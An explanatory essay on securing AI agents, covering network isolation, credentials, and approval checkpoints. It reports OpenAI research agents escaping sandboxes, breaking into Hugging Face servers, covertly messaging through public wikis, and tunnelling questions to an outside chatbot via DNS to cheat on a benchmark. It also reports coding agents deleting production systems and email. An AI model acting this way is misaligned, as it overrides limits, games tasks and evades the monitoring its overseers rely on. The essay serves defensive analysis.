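Once outside, the agents took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a relay. Modal confirmed that its own platform and isolation had not been breached. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials with write access to the site in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The agents were looking for solutions to their test tasks and had inferred that Hugging Face might host them, though some of the tasks may have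 had no solution.

Hugging Face's production servers process datasets that users upload. On 11 July, agents used flaws in this processing first to make a server disclose its secrets and then to run commands on it. They went from running code in a single worker, one of the programs that process datasets, to having administrative control across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. By 13 July, they had run code on 41 production workers, gained full control of at least one of the underlying machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

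Network restrictions also protected Hugging Face's code repositories. During the intrusion, the agents had collected a credential for the company's private network, and they used it to add the application on Modal to that network. Requests from the application then counted as internal traffic. The route ran from the sandbox to the package service, the internet, the upload function, the production workers, the private network and finally the code. Most of these steps had a legitimate purpose, and no single rule covered the entire route.

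In both of OpenAI's accounts, the route to the internet began at the package service, but the accounts differ on how the requests got out. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described agents moving through the research environment until they reached a machine with internet access. In the later technical report, Artifactory itself sent the requests. That account is probably more accurate because it rests on a longer investigation.

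Outside researchers have confirmed only part of this account. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, sent three researchers to OpenAI for a total of six days. They focused mostly on the period from 7 to 13 July, and their review did not cover the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's planned remedies. The agents were running without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production instructions and agent software could cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold.

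### Web access for reading that also allows writing

The web cache provided another route to the internet on 26 May. Agents in an unrelated workload had permission to use the internet through the cache. They found six exposed Hugging Face user credentials, used them to write to the site, and set up a small relay program there. Fifty minutes after the first write, the relay carried a Google search. OpenAI has no evidence linking this episode to the July intrusion.

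Here, the agents could properly visit the destination, and the problem was what they did there. Hugging Face is a sensible place to look up a dataset, but it also stores files and runs programs for anyone with an account. An allowlist that includes the whole site permits all of these uses unless the intermediary also checks the type of request. The gym assistant's permissions had the same gap on a smaller scale.

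Public wikis are an even simpler case, because many accept edits from anyone. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes agents that had supposedly controlled web access for a research task. They discovered that they could edit wikis and spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages to work on the task together. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on one German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Nolan (2026), in Fortune, sees a close parallel with the events that led to the Hugging Face attack.

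An intermediary can refuse requests to change a page and pass those that only fetch one. This would have stopped ordinary wiki edits, but also any task that involves filling in a form. The protection is incomplete because a request to read a page contains text chosen by the agent, which the receiving site may log or act on. Using stored copies of pages solves this problem because no outside server receives the request, but the copies can be out of date.

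### The September name-filtering incident

By September, OpenAI had moved some training to stored copies of the web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the company's account of what happened on 20 September. In a training task, an agent had to identify a person from biographical details and clues in a blog post. The agent was not supposed to have live internet access, and its web requests went to an offline copy.

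The agent's search tool returned unrelated results, and its attempts to query other search engines directly failed. It inferred that the task came from BrowseComp, a public benchmark for finding obscure information online, and downloaded the benchmark's questions and marking script from the offline copy. An offline copy keeps an agent away from live servers but still gives it access to any stored material that would help it cheat.

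When that search was also inconclusive, the agent tried to contact a public chatbot, but the web proxy, which checks web requests, blocked the attempt. However, the environment's DNS resolver could reach the public internet, and name filtering had a gap. The agent used name lookups and a public domain service to send a question to an outside chatbot, which replied that the capital of France is Paris. It then sent 18 more questions by the same route. Fourteen contained clues from the task. In the other four, the agent asked for ways to search the web, fetch websites or open a wider connection.

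The incident involved far less traffic than the July intrusion, and OpenAI called it "a lot less severe". The route was narrow, but it led to a service that can answer questions in ordinary language and may have information the offline copy lacked. Limiting the volume of outbound data would do little to stop nineteen short questions. The agent's last four questions suggest that a narrow route can help an agent look for a broader one.

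In its safety case, the argument for why the run was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not access the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for about two and a half hours.

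Business Standard reports that OpenAI afterwards added blocking at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented this access. It also limited name lookups to a short list of domains and record types. The restriction now covers the resolver, which had always been an intermediary with its own connection to the internet. Limiting lookups has little effect on an agent that works only with stored pages, but an agent that has to follow links to unfamiliar sites would often be blocked because their domains were not on the list.

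### What OpenAI's remedies address

In August, OpenAI already planned to give high-risk workloads two independent layers of network control, one at the sandbox and another in the surrounding cluster, the group of machines on which the sandboxes run. Having two layers helps if somebody misconfigures one or an agent takes control of it. An agent that controlled its own virtual machine, as on 9 July, would still face the cluster's rules.

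The value of the second layer depends on how independent it is of the first. Suppose each layer has a 1 in 100 chance of missing a particular path. If their faults are unrelated, both will miss it about once in 10,000 cases. If half of each layer's faults come from a shared mistake, such as a copied list of destinations, both will miss it about once in 200 cases, or fifty times as often. These numbers are illustrative, but such a shared mistake is easy to make. Even two fully independent layers could both have allowed connections to Artifactory, because agents needed packages, and the route through it would have stayed open. The main drawback of a second layer is delay, because each new destination may need a change in two places.

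Of the remedies, the ban on direct and transitive internet access best fits the July failure. OpenAI uses "transitive" to mean access through another system, so the ban covers the whole path. OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment after the incident. Under the new rules, high-risk workloads may use only a cached service that their job requires. Other research workloads may be allowed, case by case, to have that service fetch live pages.

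If one running copy of the cache serves stored pages to high-risk agents and fetches live pages for everyone else, the graph still contains a path from the high-risk sandboxes to the internet. The ban then depends on the cache keeping the two groups apart, which is the same sort of trust OpenAI had placed in Artifactory. Running a separate copy for high-risk agents, with no outside connection, would remove the path. OpenAI also says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the remaining supporting services, so it has evidently recognised the problem.

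The internet ban prevents more useful work than the other remedies. Agents under it cannot install a newly released package, check a current web page or complete a task whose files somebody forgot to store. Missing files also cause problems in training. OpenAI found that its models were especially prone to probe their surroundings when tools or internet access were unavailable or not working as expected, and the events of May began with two agents that could not get the files their tasks required. Cutting off the internet without checking that tasks can be done offline may therefore give agents more occasions to look for a way around the restriction. I expect that supplying a complete set of task files would matter nearly as much as adding another firewall.

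Unalterable boundaries address a failure that followed the Hugging Face intrusion. On 19 July, agents gained administrative control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. They then created load balancers, which are devices that pass internet traffic to machines behind them. These added new arrows to the graph and potentially exposed some internal systems to the internet. OpenAI now uses technical controls to keep workloads and compromised services from changing their network boundaries or creating new outbound paths. Without this protection, a correct map of the network could be wrong an hour later. The restriction prevents some legitimate jobs, such as having an agent set up a public website from start to finish, unless a person with separate authority opens the connection.

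In the red-team tests that broke OpenAI's hardened virtual machines, the agents also got past network restrictions. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents moved between systems and reached the live internet through unknown software flaws and misconfigured services. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, or easy ones that the monitors would notice.

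One flaw from these tests shows that independence is hard to achieve because two layers of control from different suppliers can still contain the same small component. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found the flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used by several popular web programs, including Envoy, which many companies use to route network traffic. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew that it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. An intermediary also has to process the data it carries before it can check it.

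The claim about hidden routes also depends on the monitors being reliable. In an earlier pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

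## Credentials and permissions that allow more than the task needs

An agent that never leaves its network can still do serious damage to the systems it works with. Its credentials and their permissions determine what it can do there. Most of those permissions predate the task, so they rarely match it.

### Where an agent's authority comes from

The wholesaler could create a database account for its agent and choose the account's rights. It could also let the agent use the sales manager's login or a service credential that several programs already share. If the job involves more than one agent, a coordinating agent may pass a token to another agent. A token is a string of characters that a service accepts as proof of certain rights.

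| Source of authority | What determined the rights | Typical excess |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | Somebody's estimate of what the agent would need | Rights left over from earlier tasks |
| A person's inherited access | That person's whole job | Everything else the person may do |
| A shared service credential | The combined needs of every program that uses it | Rights that only the other programs need |
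| A token from another agent | The first agent's own rights | Whatever the first agent did not remove |

Letting an agent inherit its user's access is the quickest arrangement and usually grants the broadest permissions, and users may not know how much access they are giving. Wang and colleagues found enough incidents in which users could not tell what an agent could access to consider a separate category for them, but later merged them into boundary violations. A shared credential can be just as broad. The one in OpenAI's package service let agents write files when they only needed to fetch them. Sharing a credential also makes it harder to tell afterwards who acted.

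A separate account is the best starting point, because the IT staff can restrict or cancel it without locking out the manager. But it does not guarantee narrow rights, since an administrator in a hurry may copy the manager's rights to the new account.

### What the permission check looks at

Suppose the sales manager asks the agent for the telephone number of customer 4,417. The agent issues a tool call to read that customer's entry. The database first identifies the caller by confirming that the credential is genuine and finding the account it belongs to. It then checks whether that account may read the entry and, if so, returns the number.

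Write rights(*c*) for the set of operations and objects that a credential *c* allows. For an operation *o* on an object *x*, the check is

allow(*c*, *o*, *x*) = 1 if (*o*, *x*) ∈ rights(*c*), and 0 otherwise.

This formula does not include the task. The database received only a credential, an operation and an object, not the question the manager had asked the agent.

Uchibeke similarly distinguishes standards that establish who an agent is from a check on what it may do in each call. This slightly overstates the difference, since tokens under OAuth, a widely used standard for delegated access, can limit the kinds of action they allow. But a limit such as "edit customers" doesn't determine whether the agent may edit a particular customer's record, such as that of customer 4,417.

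Now suppose the agent's credential can read, change or delete any of the 8,000 entries, and can also delete the whole table. If each operation on each entry counts as one action, the agent can reach 3 × 8,000 + 1 = 24,001 actions. The task permits one, so the excess is 24,000. A read-only credential would cut the excess by only about two-thirds, to 7,999, but it would remove every action that could destroy data. The blast radius is therefore a better guide to the risk than the number of actions.

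Suppose the lookup fails because part of the table is damaged, and the agent decides to delete the table and rebuild it from last night's copy. The credential includes the right to delete the table, so the database carries out the command. Every step has worked correctly, but the wholesaler has lost a day's changes, or more if the copy is incomplete. With a read-only credential, the database would have rejected the command, and the manager would have received an error message instead of the telephone number.

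### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) is the classic account of a program that uses legitimate authority for a purpose nobody intended. Its "nearly true story" took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Customers could use a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, and could name a file for its optional debugging output.

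The compiler also had to record how much computing time each customer used. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* explain that the compiler could write to the system's billing file, but ordinary users could not. A user could get the compiler to overwrite that file by naming it as the place for debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, which allowed the write.

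The compiler had the user's authority over the user's own directory and the system's authority over the billing file. The debugging output was for the user, so the compiler should have written it with the user's authority alone. The operating system received only a request from the compiler and had no way to determine which authority should apply.

An agent that serves several people can easily end up in the same position as the compiler. Suppose a warehouse clerk cannot open the salary folder but can send requests to the agent, which runs on the sales manager's login. If the clerk asks for a summary of the folder, the file system checks the manager's rights and opens it. An instruction hidden in a customer's letter could have the same effect. The compiler received the file name in a fixed place, where its programmers could have added a check, but the agent's model receives the manager's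 request, the clerk's request and the customer's letter as text and cannot reliably track whose authority applies to which words.

The episode convinced Hardy that computers needed capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable token that identifies an object and carries the right to use it. In such a system, the user gives the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of a file name. A user with no right to write to the billing file has no capability to give the compiler for that file. Similarly, the clerk's request would reach the agent with the clerk's own rights attached, so the agent could not open the salary folder.

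This protects against people who use an agent to do things they aren't authorised to do themselves. It does much less to prevent mistakes the agent makes while working for an authorised person. If the manager asks for a telephone number and the agent deletes the table instead, this safeguard may not stop it, because the agent is handling her request with her authority.

### The Kiro outage

The 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in December 2025 seems to have been a mistake of this second kind. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers allowed Kiro, AWS's AI coding tool, to make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to the newspaper, AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of their operators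 and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required.

That last detail conflicts slightly with the account by Wang and colleagues, who write that Kiro bypassed the two-person sign-off. This suggests that a sign-off was required and the agent got around it. In the newspaper's version, the engineer's access included the live system and no sign-off was required. Amazon says it later added mandatory peer review for production access, which fits the newspaper's version better. If that version is right, the excess access was the main failure, and without a sign-off there was no last chance to catch it.

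Amazon denies that AI caused the outage and blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It says the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or with manual work. It calls the outage brief, without giving a duration, and says it affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a service for analysing cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. It also says no customers contacted it about the outage. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

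The newspaper and Amazon also disagree about a second outage. According to The Decoder, the newspaper claimed that the outage involved another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer, and Amazon replied that no customer-facing service was affected. In its own statement, Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

In both accounts of the December event, a credential allowed more than somebody had expected. Amazon is right that the permission check would have let an engineer do the same damage. But whoever set those permissions probably relied on engineers to hesitate before deleting a live environment to fix a fault, and an agent may not hesitate. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but one confirmed outage and one disputed one are too few to settle the question. "User error" is a strange description if AWS had chosen to give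 its AI tools their operators' permissions, because the engineer would then have been using the tool as the company had set it up.

### Read-only agents that could write

An operator controls an agent's rights on the operator's own systems, but other people's systems may grant the agent further rights. For example, OpenAI's agents used a German wiki to share ways of cheating on tasks and avoiding OpenAI's restrictions, according to *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, Reuters, 4 September 2026). OpenAI acknowledged the next day that its agents had turned wiki sites into message boards (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki, pledges more transparency*, 2026).

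Five days after the first report, Satter and Seetharaman reported in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that investigators had found messages on more than ten further sites. One investigator counted 18 and another group 23. Most of the investigators identified a core group of wikis, text storage sites and link shorteners, two of which belonged to universities. The agents had found sites where they could leave text, although the researchers who had found the German activity thought that OpenAI had permitted them only to scan the web for answers to difficult research questions.

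The researchers inferred the read-only limit, and OpenAI had not publicly explained how or why its agents used the sites. The limit may have been only an instruction, in which case the agents had more access than they needed, from the start, to every site that accepted edits. If OpenAI enforced the limit technically, the control probably filtered requests by their form, without accounting for what some sites would do with them.

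"Read-only" guarantees less on the web than in a database. The wholesaler's database grants permission to read and also carries out the operation, so it can ensure that reading changes nothing. On the web, each site sets its visitors' permissions, and an openly editable wiki lets all of them write. OpenAI had not granted its agents that permission and could not revoke it, so it could only block their requests before they reached the site.

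The damage was modest. Satter and Seetharaman compare the messages on the newly found sites to spam and say they fell short of hacking. But the German wiki's operator spent hours cleaning up, and when a moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents created backup pages. Satter and Seetharaman also report signs of tampering with the site itself, which a researcher at King's College London called a hacking attempt, a description OpenAI disputed. Fortune (2026) reports that one user's access key ended up in a public log, where it could have given whoever read it next more access.

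### Narrower, expiring and task-bound credentials

Where the operator does control the rights, it can limit the operations and objects a credential covers. Uchibeke proposes a signed "passport" that lists an agent's capabilities and limits. In one example, a research agent may fetch web pages from certain domains, read files and make payments of up to $5,000 each and $25,000 a day. Uchibeke's policy check refuses a call if the passport is suspended or no policy covers the action. The check takes a median of 53 milliseconds, which would add less than three minutes to a job of 3,000 calls. Even with these limits, the agent could pay the wrong supplier $5,000 five times in a day unless the policy also names the permitted recipients.

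An expiry time limits how long a stolen credential can be used. A credential that lasts 15 minutes is exposed for 1/35,040 of the time that a one-year credential is. The Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI's agents found in a public dataset would have been useless if they had already expired. Expiry does little to limit the damage from a mistake during the task, because an agent can delete a table in seconds. An agent that works all night also needs its credential renewed, and if the system does this automatically without checking that the task is still running, the agent effectively has permanent access.

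A task-bound credential also includes the purpose in the check. In the telephone number example, it would allow only reads on customer 4,417 and would expire when the manager had her answer. If needs(*t*) is the set of operations and objects that task *t* requires, the database should allow only what is in both rights(*c*) and needs(*t*). Purpose binding is not yet the norm. Uchibeke cites an industry study that put its use at 37% across all industries.

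Somebody also has to work out needs(*t*). If the agent's own model does it, any misunderstanding of the task is built into the credential. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) leaves more of the work to the business application. The application publishes a list of actions, each with its required inputs and permission rules, and shows the agent only those the current user may perform. It then validates each request and carries it out itself.

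Sohail and Haider tested the design in 25 trials on a working business application. With all the protections on, the agent completed 23 tasks and took no unsafe action. With some of them off, it completed 17. The application's own permission checks caught most violations in this version, but two changes to the wrong record got through. The user was allowed to make such changes and the requests were properly formed, so they passed the application's checks. Sohail and Haider say that only the steps that ask the user to specify the record or confirm the change could have stopped these errors.

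Twenty-five trials of the inventors' own system are too few to support a general claim about safety. The two wrong records are more informative than the totals, because any system that checks only the user's rights and the form of the request has the same weakness. The trials also suggest that restrictions need not make an agent less useful. When the protected system rejected a request, it explained what was wrong, and the agent corrected itself in fewer turns. The less protected agent retried after generic errors or wrongly claimed success.

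### Delegation that can only shrink authority

Narrow credentials can widen again when agents pass work to one another. A simple rule prevents this: an agent may pass on some or all of its rights but may never add any. If *R*<sub>0</sub> is the first agent's set of rights and *R*<sub>*k*</sub> is the set after *k* handovers, then

*R*<sub>*k*</sub> ⊆ … ⊆ *R*<sub>1</sub> ⊆ *R*<sub>0</sub>.

Suppose the wholesaler's coordinating agent can read all 8,000 addresses. It gives an address-checking agent a token to read 200 of them until noon. That agent can pass on access to 50 of the 200, but it cannot grant access to any other address, permission to edit, or a later deadline. The IT staff therefore know the most access that any later agent can receive through this chain, however long it becomes.

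The rule sets only an upper limit. An agent can still hand over everything it has, and if the first agent started with the sales manager's login, that limit is too high to be much use. Combining tokens can also create new risks. If one agent supplies the right to read the customer table and another supplies the right to send email, the agent that receives both can email the table to a stranger, which neither of the other two could have done. Somebody has to check the combined rights as well as each token.

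### Tasks whose needs nobody can list in advance

When the agent merges duplicate customer entries, nobody knows which ones it should delete until it has compared them, so the easy solution is to give it permission to delete any of the 8,000.

Uchibeke describes another option, a system called AgentGuardian that derives an agent's permissions from records of its previous runs. This could work well for repetitive jobs, but the records may omit a legitimate step that comes up once a year, and they may include regular actions that went beyond the task without anyone noticing.

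The operator can also give the agent few permissions at first and let it request more. The merging agent would begin with permission to read, then ask to delete particular entries once it had found the duplicates. That request is specific enough to check, but checking is useful only if the person or program that answers can judge it. Uchibeke's specification includes an option to refer a call to somebody else, but the reference version did not yet include it.

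Which rights to grant at the start is partly a question of cost. Let *q* be the chance that the task will need a right, *d* the cost of waiting for it, *m* the chance that the agent will misuse it and *L* the resulting loss. Granting the right in advance makes sense if

*qd* > *mL*.

Suppose the agent has a 30% chance of needing to read old invoices, and waiting for permission would cost $50. Withholding the right then has an expected cost of $15. If the chance of misuse is 1 in 1,000 and the loss would be $500, granting the right has an expected cost of 50 cents, so the IT staff should grant it. Now suppose the agent has a 1% chance of needing to delete the table, and the delay again costs $50. Withholding that right has an expected cost of 50 cents, but granting it has an expected cost of $2 even if the chance of a $200,000 loss is only 1 in 100,000, so the staff should withhold it. These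 figures are invented, and in practice the chance of misuse, *m*, is the hardest to estimate because it can change with every new model. The comparison still gives a reason to withhold destructive rights that a task will rarely need, even from an agent that has behaved well.

Sometimes the operator can avoid the choice by changing the operation. The agent could mark duplicates as merged and hide them instead of deleting them, and a separate account could remove them after 30 days. The agent would finish the job without waiting for anyone, and if it hid the wrong customer, the sales manager could restore the entry. This is probably the best arrangement for the wholesaler's database. It would not have helped the Australian gym member who lost a place on the waiting list, because the booking assistant had no way to put the member back.

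## Approval checkpoints and what the approver can judge

An approval checkpoint holds an action until a person or another model allows it. Checkpoints let an operator grant a broad right without letting the agent use it freely. For example, the wholesaler's merging agent could have the right to delete any customer entry as long as the sales manager approves each deletion. This protects old customers' entries only if she can tell from the request whether an entry is a duplicate or belongs to somebody who stopped ordering in 2019.

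### A request from trigger to refusal

Every checkpoint needs a rule for which actions require approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a broad rule, under which its coding agent asked before every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a documentation page for its coding agent Codex, lists narrower triggers, including commands that need more permissions than the sandbox gives, blocked network requests and edits outside the permitted folders. Routine actions inside the sandbox run without review, so an agent could delete the letters in a connected folder without anyone being asked first.

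An approval trigger fails when it leaves out the action that matters. Wang and colleagues describe how a request phrased as routine administration led a financial firm's agent to export 45,000 customer records. The export required no approval, and the firm's systems logged it only after the data had left. An agent may also inherit the access of someone exempt from the check, as Kiro seems to have done.

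When an action does trigger a request, the approver has to understand the action. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in products show the raw command on a single line, and some ask "Allow this action?" with no context. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that 31 of 290 reports of agents damaging files involved an approval that gave the user too little information. For example, a short command to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

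A plain summary is easier to read but can omit the consequence. Suppose the sales manager sees a request to "merge 212 duplicate entries" and approves it. The summary is accurate, but the merge keeps the newer entry in each pair and discards the older one, along with its order history. She would have refused if the summary had mentioned the order histories, and reading it more carefully would not have revealed the problem. If the agent wrote the summary, it may have left them out because it misunderstood what a merge does.

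The approver also needs to know what the task is. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people who did not work in software to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had requested. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any data, recipient or amount. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of those seven actions. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for, and twelve let it read private messages.

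Some of those participants may have liked the idea of the call. A user who understands an action and has the authority to request it can add it to the agent's mandate by approving it. A colleague answering requests while the sales manager is on holiday does not have that authority. If the agent asks to export the customer table, this colleague can judge only whether an export sounds plausible.

An approval can cover one action, the rest of the session or every similar action from then on. Many users choose the last option. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Nearly all of those users had a rule that allowed any command, either outright or in effect. Suppose the sales manager approves the deletion of a real duplicate and clicks "don't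 ask again". An hour later, the agent can delete an inactive customer without asking her, because the saved rule allows every use of the delete function, regardless of why she approved the first one.

An agent may keep working after an approver refuses its request. OpenAI instructs Codex agents to respond to a denied request by finding a materially safer path or stopping to ask the user. This keeps one mistaken refusal from ending a long job, but the agent may return with another way of doing what the approver did not want done. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends letting users distinguish between refusing a single action and ruling out the whole approach.

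A director of alignment research at Meta watched an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source system, start deleting her email. Wang and colleagues report that she sent repeated stop commands from her phone without effect and had to get to her computer to end the program. By then, the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 messages. Yan notes that she had told the agent to confirm before acting, but nothing in the software blocked the deletions until she approved them.

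### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many requests. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's proposal with less scrutiny than it would otherwise get. Fewer prompts should reduce fatigue, but they may do little about automation bias. A well-rested manager who has seen 500 correct merges has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, so a more reliable agent can make its rare mistakes harder to catch.

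Anthropic tested how well people catch a dangerous request among ordinary ones. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run whatever the tester answered. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

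The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue does not explain the low starting point. The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and people protecting their own files might do better. Yan's participants blocked far more, though they saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were out of scope. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it published the study to explain why it was replacing manual approval.

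Experience and caution do not reliably protect people from fatigue. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who did not. Heavier users may hear of more incidents and face more prompts, but the association between knowing of a problem and approving without close review remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

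In the survey, developers who inspected diffs, which show what changed between two versions of a file, less often approved destructive commands, access to secrets or changes to live systems without careful review. The survey relied on self-reports and cannot establish that inspecting diffs caused this, but it is plausible that people review more carefully when they have something specific to check.

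### What an approval rate shows

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how often people and models approve coding agents' actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the earlier approval rate for individual prompts, and *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) covers use from late 2025 to early 2026. OpenAI has published a figure for requests that another model reviews.

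| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude Code prompts that users approved | 93% in the earlier post, 97% in August 2026 |
| Claude Code sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% for new users, over 40% for users with 750 sessions |
| Interactive Claude Code sessions that started with permission checks bypassed | 25% in August 2026 |
| Claude Code plans that users rejected | 39% in August 2026 |
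| Codex requests that the reviewing model approved | Around 99% |

These percentages measure different things. Sessions with full auto-approval produce no approval prompts, so the 97% covers only users who still received them.

A high approval rate doesn't show that the approvers were careless. Suppose an agent makes 15,000 requests a year, or about 60 each working day, and one in 1,000 is out of scope. A reviewer who catches 90% of the 15 out-of-scope requests misses 1.5 a year. One who catches 50% misses 7.5. Yet their approval rates will be almost the same. Let *s* be the share of requests that are out of scope, *c* the share of those that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of acceptable requests that the reviewer refuses for other reasons. The approval rate is

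1 − [*sc* + (1 − *s*)*f*].

If both reviewers refuse 3% of acceptable requests, perhaps because they want the agent to try a different method, the better one approves 96.91% of all requests and the worse one 96.95%, both of which round to 97%. A reviewer who refused every unacceptable request and nothing else would approve 99.9%, more than the average Claude Code user does.

To estimate *c*, somebody has to plant requests that the reviewer should refuse, as Anthropic did. At the catch rate of Anthropic's testers, a reviewer would miss about 13 of the 15. The risk also depends on how much harm each missed request does, because one might delete a temporary file and another the customer table.

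The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people exercise judgement when they have something substantial to judge. But a user may reject a plan because it is clumsy, so the figure does not measure how well people spot danger. The same caution applies to interruptions. As users gain experience, they interrupt Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections, followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much.

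### Approval by another model

If people approve nearly everything, a second model may be better at reviewing requests. Codex's auto-review mode sends requests that would have gone to the user to a separate reviewing agent, and the main agent gains no new permissions. OpenAI says it separates the two because training pushes the main agent towards completing the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether one proposed action should run. Codex sessions in this mode stop for human approval about 200 times less often.

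Anthropic's version checks actions in two stages. A fast check errs towards blocking, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the first flags. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. In one internal case, somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. The reviewing model detected the mismatch, which a person glancing at the role's name might well have missed.

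In the August experiment, the reviewing model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. Willison accepts that this is better than constant human approval but points out that 11% still got through. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, the model missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be about 10% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so they exclude anything that everybody overlooked. The model wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls.

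In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but treated something in the session as consent. For example, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the model took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. In other cases, it relied on an earlier approval of a similar action. A person who clicks "don't ask again" makes a similar mistake. Anthropic says it has found no rewording of the model's instructions that fixes the model's error without making things worse overall.

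Evidence from ordinary use also favours the model, but less clearly. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and another model graded the harm.

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI ran its own preliminary experiments with auto-review, which was not operating during the intrusion. It found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. The claim does not include the number of runs or the number of harmless actions that auto-review would also have flagged. Without the second figure, readers cannot tell how well auto-review separates dangerous actions from harmless ones, because a reviewer that flagged everything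 would also pass the test.

A replay also cannot show what the agents would have done after a refusal. Persistence helps an agent get past a reviewer, just as it helps an agent get out of a sandbox. If a reviewer catches 90% of dangerous attempts, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts is approved. OpenAI's agents rarely gave up, so a limit on refusals matters as much as the catch rate. Claude Code returns the decision to a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, or ends the run if no person is available.

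Even a perfect reviewer can judge only the requests it receives. The agents wrote their first notes in OpenAI's package service using a credential that OpenAI had given them. If a product treated writing to that service as a routine permitted action, the reviewer would never have seen those notes. Auto-review would probably have disrupted the intrusion, since so many later steps looked dangerous, but the replay is weak evidence that auto-review would have prevented it.

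### Fewer checkpoints before irreversible actions

Another way to reduce approval fatigue is to ask less often and give the approver more information each time. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes that an agent should pause when it lacks required information, cannot confirm the current state of a system, or is about to make a commitment or high-impact change that the user has not explicitly approved. In the last case, the agent should state the consequences and ask for approval of that exact step. The sales manager would then learn about the order histories before the merge.

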